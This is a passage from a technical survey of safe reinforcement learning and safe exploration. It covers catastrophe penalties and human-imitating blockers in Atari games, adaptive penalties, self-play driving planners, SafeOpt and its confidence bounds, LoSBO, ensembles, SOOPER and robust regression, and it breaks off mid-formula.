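They picked outcomes that a player can avert just before they happen, so $H$ is small. During the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of the slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions. After that, a classifier trained to imitate the person did the blocking. The shaping baseline started with the same human oversight, but afterwards it received a penalty for each catastrophe and nothing blocked its actions.

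The penalty was 46 points larger than the best score any agent had achieved in Pong, and 15,000 points larger in Road Runner, so no later reward could make a catastrophe worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm clipped every reward to $+1$ or $-1$, so that game does not test a penalty large enough to outweigh later rewards.

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The shaping baseline caused far fewer, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the three games. Agents with blocking caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, blocking reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

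Saunders and colleagues tested two possible explanations in Pong. The agent chose its actions at random according to probabilities from its network, so it might occasionally pick a bad action by chance. Alternatively, continued learning might be erasing what it had learned about catastrophes. They counted how often the agent with blocking attempted a catastrophe, with the randomness and the learning each switched on or off. The table gives attempts per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

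| Choice of action | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random, using the network's probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

The normal agent attempted about one catastrophe every 83 episodes. Removing the randomness while learning continued raised the rate, whereas switching off learning lowered it in both rows. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the main cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they train on new data. Once the agent mostly avoids the bottom of the screen, its recent experience contains few catastrophes. Updates based on other situations then gradually change the same weights, until the agent tries the bad action again and another penalty corrects it. The network's probability for a catastrophic action kept moving between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3 even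 after the agent had mastered the game.

The table describes attempts by an agent whose catastrophes were blocked, so it is indirect evidence about the shaping baseline. But both agents had similar penalties and the same kind of network, and forgetting explains well why the baseline's rate levelled off above zero. The theorems do not cover forgetting, because they concern the policy with the highest return and this network never converged to one.

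Stopping training before deployment would end the forgetting, but the network's safety would depend on when training stopped. A network frozen while its probability of a catastrophic action was 0.3 would remain dangerous. Someone would still have to check whether the frozen network was safe, which a penalty does not do.

### A penalty close to the walls

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) tested penalties in four simulated physical tasks. In two, the planner had to steer a ball towards a moving target without leaving a line segment or a cube. In the other two, it had to fly a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. Crossing a boundary ended the run.

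Dalal and colleagues penalised planners inside a margin along the boundaries. They tried six margin widths between 0.08 and 0.23, where the ball's space and the spaceship's corridor were each 1 unit across, and trained 10 planners for each width in each task. At every width, a significant share of the evaluation runs ended in a violation. The best width differed between tasks, with no clear trend. This reward shaping improved returns in the ball tasks but made them strongly negative in the spaceship tasks. A safety layer, which corrects each action before the planner carries it out, prevented all violations in the same tasks.

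These results show that this kind of shaping is hard to tune, but they are weaker evidence against a penalty above the theoretical threshold. Dalal and colleagues varied only the width of the margin and kept the penalty on the same scale as the original reward, at $-1$ for the ball and $-1000$ for the spaceship. The design may also have made crashing the better option in some states. A spaceship that needs five steps to back out of the margin would lose about 5,000, more than the 1,000 it can earn at the target, while hitting the wall on the next step would end the run and the penalties. This would explain the poor spaceship results, which Dalal and colleagues call surprising, but they do not test this explanation. A large penalty for crashing would remove this incentive.

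### Too small, too large and adaptive

A huge penalty creates problems during learning, although in theory a designer who is unsure of the threshold can choose one. Thomas and colleagues found that a larger $C$ led to substantially fewer violations but slower gains in reward. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) warns that collision penalties can make a driving planner's estimates of future reward too pessimistic. Early in training, nearly every attempt to drive ends badly, so the planner may learn not to move before it discovers that it can reach its goal. The paper suggests providing enough positive reward early on and more random exploration. Massiani and colleagues note that extreme penalties can also make the numerical problem unstable, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

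A simple penalty can work well in tests if its size is well chosen. In a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, penalty methods found useful policies that satisfied the constraints and did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm designed specifically for such constraints. But the right size is hard to choose because it depends on the rewards, the dynamics and the learning algorithm.

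An adaptive penalty changes during training. The practical algorithm of Thomas and colleagues does this in a simple way, by recomputing $C$ from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the penalty in response to measured harm. Their planner learns a model of the world and must keep its expected cumulative cost below a limit $C$ (here a limit on cost, not the per-step penalty above). Since the model may be wrong, they add a margin to the cost that it predicts for each action:

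$$c(s,a) + \kappa\,u(s,a).$$

The term $u(s,a)$ is larger where the model is less certain. In a small problem, it can be $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the planner has tried action $a$ in state $s$. The scale $\kappa$ determines how cautious the planner is about this uncertainty. The planner may break the limit if $\kappa$ is too low, but if $\kappa$ is too high, the planner explores too little and training can become unstable.

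After each episode, Ma and colleagues compare the cost that the planner actually incurred, $J_c$, with the limit:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \kappa + \alpha\,(J_c - C)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small positive number that sets the speed of adjustment. If the limit is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, an episode with a cost of 30 raises $\kappa$ by 2, and one with a cost of 5 lowers it by 0.5. Methods based on Lagrange multipliers use a similar update for the weight on the cost itself.

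Ma and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a different version of the method, in which the margin $u$ is fixed. If there are finitely many states and actions and $u is large enough, then with high probability every policy during training keeps its *expected* cost within the limit. They found this margin so conservative that sometimes no policy satisfied the inflated limit, so they introduced the adaptive scale. The adaptive version loses the guarantee because it becomes more cautious only after an episode has exceeded the cost limit. That is acceptable if the cost is wear on a motor, but much less so if it is a collision with a pedestrian. They report fewer violations than earlier safe-learning methods, both in environments with camera images and in simpler ones.

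### Driving planners trained with rewards

Driving simulators now let researchers train planners on far more experience than Saunders or Dalal and their colleagues had. Much of this work uses *self-play*, in which copies of the same planner control many vehicles at once and learn from their encounters with one another.

The penalties remain simple. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in GPUDrive, one of these simulators. A vehicle receives a single penalty for colliding, because the simulator then removes it. It receives a smaller penalty for as long as it is off the road. Removal ends the vehicle's run, much as Massiani and colleagues assume failure does, so a planner that crashes also loses any positive rewards it would have received later.

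*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports how often planners trained this way were at fault in collisions, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and up to $10^{11}$ training steps, counted across all vehicles. With a simple reward, the at-fault collision rate stayed close to zero throughout training when the planners drove among others like themselves. The rate was about ten times higher when the same planners drove among vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead, and it did not fall steadily with more training.

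One would expect this from the penalty argument. The theorems identify the best policy for one set of transition probabilities, which for a driving planner depend on how other drivers behave. In different traffic, the same policy may no longer be optimal or safe. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* points to GigaFlow, a system that trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days, as a promising response. GigaFlow varies the reward weights during training, so its vehicles drive in many styles and each planner trains in more varied traffic.

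Collision rates also do not measure how severe the collisions are. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner trained with self-play collided at an average of 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the same network trained only to imitate a fixed set of examples. However, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) found that planners trained with self-play but no human examples drove very fast and swerved around other vehicles. A planner that avoids collisions this way may earn a high reward and still be unacceptable on a public road.

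A planner can also avoid a penalty without avoiding the danger that the penalty is meant to prevent. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a planner that its developers hope to use in real traffic in Tartu, Estonia. They had penalised it for running red lights, and it learned to cross the junction through the oncoming lane, where the penalty did not apply. A larger penalty would only have increased the incentive to take this detour. The developers propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction by any route while the light is red.

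## Bayesian regression and confidence bounds

A planner trained with penalties usually has to encounter a danger before it learns to avoid it, whereas Bayesian regression can help predict the danger in advance. An engineer starts with a few actions known to be safe, measures their results, and lets the system try a new action only if even a pessimistic prediction of its result is acceptable. Theorems make this method rigorous, but the margin they require depends on a number that engineers rarely know, and published implementations have generally used a guess instead.

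### From a prior to a prediction

Suppose a drone has to fly past a wall. Let $f(x)$ be its clearance from the wall in metres when it flies at speed $x$, with a negative value meaning a collision. Nobody knows $f$, but each flight gives a noisy measurement of it at one speed.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Before collecting data, the engineer chooses a prior mean, usually zero, and a *kernel* $k(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

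$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\theta^2}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the prior standard deviation, and the length scale $\theta$ determines how far apart two speeds can be before their clearances are almost unrelated. After $t$ measurements $y_t = (y_1, \dots, y_t)$, Bayes' rule gives a posterior mean and variance at every speed:

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^{\top}(K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} y_t,$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^{\top}(K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

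The vector $k_t(x)$ holds the covariances between $x$ and the measured speeds, the matrix $K_t$ holds those among the measured speeds, and $\lambda$ is the assumed variance of the noise.

Take $s = 2$ metres, $\theta = 1$ metre per second and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A single flight at 3 metres per second measures a clearance of 1.8 metres. The predictions are then:

| Speed (m/s) | Mean $\mu$ (m) | Standard deviation $\sigma$ (m) | $\mu - 2\sigma$ (m) |
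|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| 3.2 | 1.76 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| 3.4 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 3.5 | 1.58 | 0.94 | −0.30 |
| 6.0 | 0.02 | 2.00 | −3.98 |

The last column is a lower confidence bound. If the drone may fly only at speeds where this bound is at least zero, it can go up to about 3.4 metres per second. Suppose it flies at that speed and measures 1.6 metres. The prediction at 3.8 metres per second now has a mean of 1.21 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so the lower bound is 0.32. The drone may therefore try 3.8 next, although it has never flown faster than 3.4.

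The standard deviation depends on which speeds the drone has tried but not on the clearances it measured. If the true clearance varies faster than the kernel implies, the band does not widen to reflect this unless somebody changes the kernel.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt, which looks for the input that maximises an unknown function $f$ while trying only inputs for which $f(x)$ is at least a threshold $h$.

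1. *Start from a seed set* $S_0$ of inputs known to be safe.
2. *Compute a lower bound $l_t(x)$ and an upper bound $u_t(x)$* from the Gaussian process. SafeOpt intersects each new band with the earlier ones, so the band never widens.
3. *Expand the safe set.* An input $x'$ joins the set if some input $x$ already in it satisfies $l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. Here $d$ is the distance between inputs and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of $f$, meaning that $f$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance.
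4. *Choose an input to try.* The candidates are safe inputs that might have the highest value and safe inputs whose measurement might enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt picks the candidate with the widest band.
5. *Measure, update the Gaussian process and repeat.*

In the drone example, the first flight gives a lower bound of 1.60 metres on the clearance at 3 metres per second. If the clearance changes by at most 2 metres for each extra metre per second, every speed within 0.8 metres per second of 3 is safe.

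SafeOpt cannot cross a gap. If the clearance were negative between 4 and 5 metres per second but positive again at 6, the drone would never learn this, because it could reach 6 only by way of speeds that it must not try. The theorem therefore compares SafeOpt with the best input it could have reached safely. It makes these assumptions:

- the set of inputs is finite, and the seed set is non-empty and contains only safe inputs;
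- $f$ has a known Lipschitz constant $L$;
- the complexity of $f$ relative to the kernel, measured by its squared *RKHS norm*, is at most a known number $B$;
- the noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and its size never exceeds a known limit.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every input SafeOpt tries is safe and, after enough rounds, it finds an input whose value is within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the best reachable value. This probability covers the whole search, not each trial separately. If the assumptions hold, this is a full safety guarantee for the search, but it does not extend to a planner trained afterwards.

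The cost is a very wide band. The bounds are $\mu \pm \beta_t\sigma$, with the multiplier

$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)}.$$

Sui and colleagues write $\beta_t$ for the quantity under the root. The *information gain* $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could give about the function, given the kernel. With $\gamma_t = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $t = 10$, the multiplier is at least 994. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, a drone would then need a predicted clearance of about 300 metres. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that overly conservative bounds slow the algorithm considerably.

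The SafeOpt experiments used 100 random functions, a set of film ratings, and measurements of muscle activity in rats that had received electrical stimulation after spinal injuries. For the films and the rats, the algorithm chose among responses that others had already recorded, so no viewer or animal was at risk. SafeOpt rarely chose an input below the threshold, while a standard algorithm without the safety restriction soon did. Rare failures are consistent with a bound that holds with high probability, but these results cannot confirm the theorem unless the experiments used its multiplier. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) infer from the SafeOpt paper's descriptions that the experiments used some rule of thumb instead.

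### A smaller multiplier and an unknown norm

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a much tighter bound. It allows the multiplier

$$\beta_t = \|f\|_k + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \log(1/\delta)\big)},$$

where $\|f\|_k$ is the RKHS norm and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. The regression must also use a noise variance $\lambda$ of at least 1, even if the real noise is smaller. Since nobody knows the norm exactly, an algorithm has to use an upper limit for it.

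RKHS stands for "reproducing kernel Hilbert space", the set of functions that a kernel generates. It contains every weighted sum of the form $f(x) = \sum_i a_i k(x,x_i)$, and limits of such sums. For such a sum, the squared norm is

$$\|f\|_k^2 = \sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j\, k(x_i,x_j).$$

The norm limits both the size of the function and how fast it can vary:

$$|f(x)| \le \|f\|_k \sqrt{k(x,x)},$$

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le \|f\|_k \sqrt{k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x')}.$$

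With the drone's kernel, a norm of 1 means the clearance never exceeds 2 metres and changes by at most 0.97 metres between speeds of 3 and 3.5 metres per second. A norm of 5 raises these limits to 10 metres and 4.85 metres.

Suppose that after many flights the Gaussian process predicts a clearance of 1.5 metres at some new speed, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If $R = 0.1$, the information gain is 10 and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term of the multiplier is 0.56.

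| Assumed norm | Multiplier $\beta$ | Lower bound on clearance | May the drone try it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.03 m | Yes |
| 5 | 5.56 | −0.17 m | No |

Both rows use the same drone, data and fitted model. The answer changes when the assumed norm passes 4.44, so whoever chooses the norm effectively decides whether the flight counts as safe. More data would help by shrinking $\sigma$, but the multiplier depends on the norm however many flights there are.

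### Tuning a real quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, applied a modified SafeOpt to a real four-rotor drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. A simple controller calculated how far the drone should pitch, using one adjustable number, or gain, for its position error and another for its velocity. In every trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and more tracking error or control effort lowered its score.

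The algorithm could choose among 10,000 combinations of the two gains, some of which would certainly have crashed the drone. It started from gains that were stable but performed poorly. Berkenkamp and colleagues meant to set the safety threshold slightly below the initial score, because the algorithm could not have expanded the safe set if the two had been equal. After 30 trials the drone moved to its new position smoothly and quickly, and no trial had fallen below the threshold. An ordinary Bayesian search would have begun with the gains it was most uncertain about, which make the drone unstable.

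This was an impressive result for 2015, but the theorem does not cover it, because Berkenkamp and colleagues set the multiplier to 2, dropped the Lipschitz constant and chose the kernel's settings by hand. For instance, they chose the length scale because they believed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 leads to very different performance. "Safe" here also means a good enough score, and they claim only that a controller with such a score is likely to be stable. Even if one treated the trials as independent, 30 trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, by the formula given earlier.

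The method also scales poorly. With 100 possible values for each gain, two gains give 10,000 combinations and four give 100 million. Fiedler and colleagues consider such grids impractical for more than about three parameters, whereas a neural planner may have millions. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, the later paper that Sun and Shoukry cite, adds separate constraints on quantities other than performance, but it is still about tuning controller parameters.

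### A rover that must be able to return

Each flight in the drone example starts afresh, but a rover on Mars has to continue from wherever its last move left it. A crater may have a flat, harmless floor but sides too steep for the rover to climb out. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated this problem in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), using satellite terrain data. An ordinary exploration method soon got stuck in a crater. Their method, which requires the rover to be able to return with a set probability, covered more ground.

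Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause combined the idea of returning with SafeOpt's confidence bounds in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). They assume that the rover knows where each action will take it but not which places are safe. A Gaussian process predicts the unknown safety function from noisy measurements. Before the rover may visit a new state, the state has to pass three checks:

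- its lower confidence bound is above the threshold;
- the rover can reach it through states that are already certified;
- from there, the rover can get back to the certified set without leaving safe states.

The third check looks ahead in the same way as Krasowski and colleagues' verified actions. Given a safe starting set, a known Lipschitz constant and a valid bound on the RKHS norm, the theorem guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the rover never visits an unsafe state, never gets trapped, and explores everything it could safely reach, up to a stated accuracy. Despite its place in Sun and Shoukry's grouping, the method neither maximises a reward nor limits an expected cost.

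In the experiment, the rover failed if it tried to climb a slope steeper than 30 degrees. Turchetta and colleagues compared their method with versions that lacked parts of it. A rover that avoided steep slopes but ignored the need to return could end up in a state with no safe action. A rover that also ignored the confidence bounds was liable to attempt the steep slopes. However, this experiment used a fixed multiplier of 2, as the quadrotor experiment did.

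A rover can learn which places are safe and still earn little reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Wachi and Sui repeated the Mars test with rewards attached to the terrain. Turchetta's method earned only 34% as much as a planner that knew the rewards and the safe states from the start, because it explores without regard to reward. Wachi and Sui's algorithm, which pursues reward, earned more.

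### How often a guessed multiplier fails

Fiedler and colleagues know of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants before theirs that used a theoretically valid multiplier. Researchers instead used a constant, such as 2, 3 or 4, which removes the theoretical guarantee. Tuning the constant by trial and error would defeat SafeOpt's purpose, because researchers would find out that a value was too small by having an accident.

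They tested how much this matters on functions for which they knew the RKHS norm. In the first test, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With a multiplier of 2, the true function left the band somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the rate must have been very high for some functions and low for others. The average probably overstates the problem for interpolation, because the data came from inputs between 0 and 1 while the check covered inputs from −2 to 2.

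The second test is more relevant because it ran SafeOpt itself and counted the runs that tried an unsafe input. It again used 100 functions with a norm of 10, with 10,000 runs on each.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, norm understated as 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
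| Valid formula, true norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, norm overstated as 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The column for the worst function matters most because SafeOpt's theorem concerns one fixed, unknown function, and an engineer cannot know in advance whether their system resembles the average function or the worst one. For the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with a multiplier of 2 were unsafe. With the norm understated as 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the algorithm's stated failure probability was 1%.

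Overstating the norm is safe, but it soon makes the confidence band so wide that the algorithm cannot certify anything beyond its starting point. This happened in 30% of runs even with the true norm.

A wrong kernel can also cause failures. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the algorithm the true norm but a length scale four times too long, they again saw unsafe runs. The rate is unclear because they report 12.57% across all runs but only 9.43% for the worst function, and an average cannot exceed the worst case.

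In a shorter account from 2025, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe conclude that engineers cannot currently derive a reliable bound on the norm from what they usually know about a system. Many expressions for the norm exist, but most require the function itself. Measurements can show that an assumed norm is too small. For example, by the first inequality above, a drone clearance of 3 metres at some speed implies a norm of at least 1.5. But no finite set of measurements can show that an assumed norm is large enough, because the function could vary sharply between them.

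This is a serious objection to the claim that SafeOpt makes real systems safe, but it does not refute the theorem. Someone with a sound reason to believe a particular bound could still use it. Fiedler and colleagues also found that the modern formula often gives bands not much wider than the usual guesses, so the main obstacle is not knowing the norm.

### A limit on slope instead

Their remedy, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization or LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. Suppose the measurement $y_t$ at input $x_t$ is wrong by at most $E$, and $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. Then for any other input $x$,

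$$f(x) \ge f(x_t) - L\,d(x_t,x) \ge y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x).$$

LoSBO certifies $x$ if the right-hand side is at least $h$. In the drone example, if the measured clearance is 1.8 metres, the error is at most 0.1 metres and the slope is at most 2, LoSBO certifies every speed within 0.85 metres per second of the tested speed. It still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified speed to try next, so a bad model can waste trials but cannot make them unsafe.

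LoSBO needs a safe seed set, a valid Lipschitz constant and a hard limit on the noise. If all three assumptions hold, every input it tries is certain to be safe, whereas SafeOpt's theorem guarantees safety only with high probability. Normally distributed noise violates the third assumption because it is unbounded. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding the best reachable input, though it performed best in tests by Fiedler and colleagues.

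A Lipschitz constant is easier to discuss than an RKHS norm. An engineer can ask how much clearance a drone could lose for each extra metre per second, and may be able to answer from physics or a detailed simulator. But the constant is not always easy to know, and engineers cannot safely estimate it by experiment, because the experiments would already have to be safe. The tests of LoSBO avoided this difficulty by calculating the slope from the true function and adding 10%. They show that the method works well with a good constant, but not how often engineers can supply one.

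### Learning the risk of each action

Bayesian methods can also use models other than Gaussian processes. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) deals with a world with finitely many states and counts what each action has led to. A Dirichlet distribution turns these counts into probabilities for the next state and a measure of how uncertain those probabilities are.

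If "crash" and "no crash" each start with a count of 1, 98 safe attempts bring the counts to 1 and 99. The estimated crash probability is then 1%, with a standard deviation of about 1%. Mitta and colleagues then use Cantelli's inequality, which limits how likely a quantity is to exceed its mean by a given amount. Here it gives at least 94% confidence that the crash probability is below 5%.

For risk over several steps, the method approximates the mean and variance by treating the risk as a linear function of the transition probabilities, so the resulting confidence is also approximate. The planner must also be able to observe which nearby states are unsafe. But the method needs no RKHS norm, and it does not assume that neighbouring states are equally safe, which helps when one step separates a pavement from a road.

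### Ensembles of neural networks

Gaussian processes and tables of counts work poorly on camera images and large datasets, so designers of neural planners often use an *ensemble*. They train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and treat the spread of the networks' predictions as $\sigma$. The networks are a rough substitute for samples from a Bayesian posterior.

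*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos et al., 2020) is an early example in driving. It uses an ensemble of networks, each trained on human driving to score possible trajectories. In the cautious version, the planner picks the trajectory whose worst score is highest. If three networks score a quick turn at 9, 9 and 2 and a slow one at 7, 6 and 6, the planner chooses the slow turn, even though the quick one has the higher average. Strong disagreement between the networks can also trigger a request for human help, which is useful on roads unlike those in the training data.

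However, disagreement between the networks does not give a confidence bound, because networks with the same design and data can make the same mistake. If five of them predict clearances of 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6 metres, their standard deviation is only 0.06 metres, but training does not guarantee that the true clearance is near 1.5 metres. A Gaussian process can also be overconfident, but a theorem gives conditions under which its confidence band is valid.

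### SOOPER

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, the most developed recent attempt to combine these theorems with neural planners. SOOPER starts from a *prior policy*, a cautious but mediocre policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The learned planner tries to improve on this policy in the real world, and the prior policy takes over whenever the learned planner might exceed a budget $d$ for the expected total cost of a run.

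At each step $t$, SOOPER adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come:

$$\Phi = c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t).$$

$\gamma$ is again the discount factor, and $Q$ is the predicted cost if the system takes the proposed action now and follows the prior policy from then on. SOOPER makes $Q$ pessimistic by raising the predicted cost of every step in proportion to the model's uncertainty $\sigma$. The learned planner keeps control while $\Phi$ is below $d$.

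Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and $\gamma^t$ is 0.6. If $Q$ is 8, then $\Phi$ is 8.8 and the action goes ahead. If $Q$ is 12, then $\Phi$ is 11.2 and the prior policy takes over.

The planner trains in simulations run with the learned world model. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the planner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned. The planner therefore benefits from avoiding a takeover only if it can outperform the prior policy. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will shrink $\sigma$ and reduce unnecessary takeovers.

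Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. They assume that:

- the noise in the dynamics is independent and normally distributed;
- the dynamics, reward, cost and model uncertainty have known Lipschitz constants;
- the dynamics have an RKHS norm below a known limit;
- the model's confidence band contains the true dynamics in every episode;
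- from every state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best policy within the budget.

This limits only average harm, and Wendl and colleagues list as future work constraints that must hold with high probability in particular states. The third assumption requires the same unknown norm that makes SafeOpt's guarantee hard to use. The last assumption can also be hard to meet, since a policy that is cautious in a simulator may be less cautious on a real floor with less grip.

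The theorem also requires a very strong penalty on uncertainty. Suppose the system has six state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99, a confidence multiplier of 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the kernel's values are at most 1, the formula multiplies the uncertainty by about 6,800. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would add 6.8 to the predicted cost of a step, nearly seven times the largest real cost. With a penalty that large, the prior policy would usually stay in control until the model was extremely accurate.

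In practice, SOOPER estimates $\sigma$ from the spread of an ensemble of neural networks. Wendl and colleagues report that these estimates were reliable in experiments, but this does not establish the fourth assumption. In five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the prior policy, SOOPER kept the measured average cost within the limit throughout training. It obtained at least as much reward as any competing method that also stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit in a cart-pole task using small greyscale images as input.

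The hardest test used a remote-controlled race car that chose actions 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of the prior policy and kept the cost within its limit throughout training. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation could give that a neural planner can learn safely on real hardware with delayed controls and sensors.

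## Robust regression and limits on network sensitivity

Gaussian-process bounds depend on a kernel and a norm that engineers largely have to guess. Two other approaches try to control the errors of neural networks directly. One fits a model of the dynamics against the worst case that the data allow, which makes its predictions less confident far from the data. The other limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. Sun and Shoukry list an example of each under Bayesian and robust regression, but the two approaches solve different problems, and neither can replace the other.

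Statisticians usually use "robust regression" to mean a fit that a few bad measurements cannot distort. If a drone's clearance measures about 1.5 metres on nine flights and a faulty sensor then reports 40 metres, such a fit gives the last reading little weight. Neither approach here discounts outliers in this way, and doing so could be harmful in safety work, because an unusual reading may be the only record of a real danger.

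### A game against the worst case

A drone that lands slowly collects data only about slow landings. When it tries a faster one, it passes through combinations of height and speed that are rare or missing in the data, although the physics is the same. This is called *covariate shift*, which means that the inputs in use differ from those in training while the relation from input to output stays the same. A bent propeller would not be covariate shift, because it would change the relation itself. In safe exploration, this shift is deliberate, since every new manoeuvre has to go slightly beyond the earlier ones.

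In *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019) start from a standard physical model of the robot and learn only the force or torque that the model leaves out. For a landing drone, the missing force is the ground effect, an aerodynamic disturbance close to the floor.

The regression is a game between an estimator and an adversary. For each state, the estimator chooses a probability distribution for the missing force. The adversary chooses the true distribution to make these predictions as bad as possible on the states of the planned trajectory, but on the training states its choice must reproduce certain averages of the data to within a tolerance $\lambda$. The adversary therefore has much more freedom where there are no measurements than where there are many.

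The game scores the estimator relative to a base distribution, which is a deliberately vague first guess with variance $\sigma_0^2$. With suitable choices, the solution is a normal distribution whose variance at state $x$ is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{2\,r(x)\,\theta + 1/\sigma_0^2}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{P_{\text{train}}(x)}{P_{\text{plan}}(x)}.$$

The *density ratio* $r(x)$ is how common a state is in the training data divided by how common it is on the planned trajectory. Training sets the positive number $\theta$. If $\theta$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are both 1, the variance is 0.33 where a state is equally common in the training data and on the trajectory, and 0.83 where it is ten times rarer in the training data. Where there are no training data, the ratio is zero and the variance returns to 1, its value in the first guess.

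The two densities are not known exactly, so Liu and colleagues estimate them by placing a small smooth bump on every data point and adding up the bumps. The uncertainty is therefore only as accurate as this estimate.

The kernel of a Gaussian process fixes in advance which states count as similar. Robust regression can instead use a neural network to learn from the measurements which features of the state matter.

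### From prediction error to a tube

Suppose every state on the planned trajectory lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of some training state. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the true missing force and $\hat L$ that of the fitted model. Between the training state and the new one, the truth changes by at most $L\epsilon$ and the prediction by at most $\hat L\epsilon$, so the gap between them grows by at most $(L+\hat L)\epsilon$. Liu and colleagues add this to a bound on the error at the training states:

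$$\big(y - \hat f(x)\big)^2 \le \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2RB + 1/\sigma_0^2}} + \sqrt{\lambda} + (L+\hat L)\,\epsilon\right)^2.$$

Here $y$ is the true value, $\hat f(x)$ is the prediction, $R$ is the smallest estimated density ratio on the training data and $B$ is a lower limit on $\theta$. If $R = 0.5$, $B = 1$, $\sigma_0^2 = 1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $L + \hat L = 2$, the first two terms are 0.71 and 0.10. The bound on the squared error is then about 1.0 at a distance of 0.1 from the data and about 7.9 at a distance of 1.

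A wrong force prediction pushes the robot off its planned path, while the feedback controller pulls it back. Liu and colleagues prove that the tracking error, which combines position and velocity, shrinks exponentially towards a ball of radius $\gamma\,\epsilon_m$. Here $\epsilon_m$ is the largest prediction error in the region where the robot moves, and $\gamma$ depends on the robot's inertia and the controller's gains (it is not the discount factor). For a robot with one joint,

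$$\gamma = \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\Lambda^2} + 4},$$

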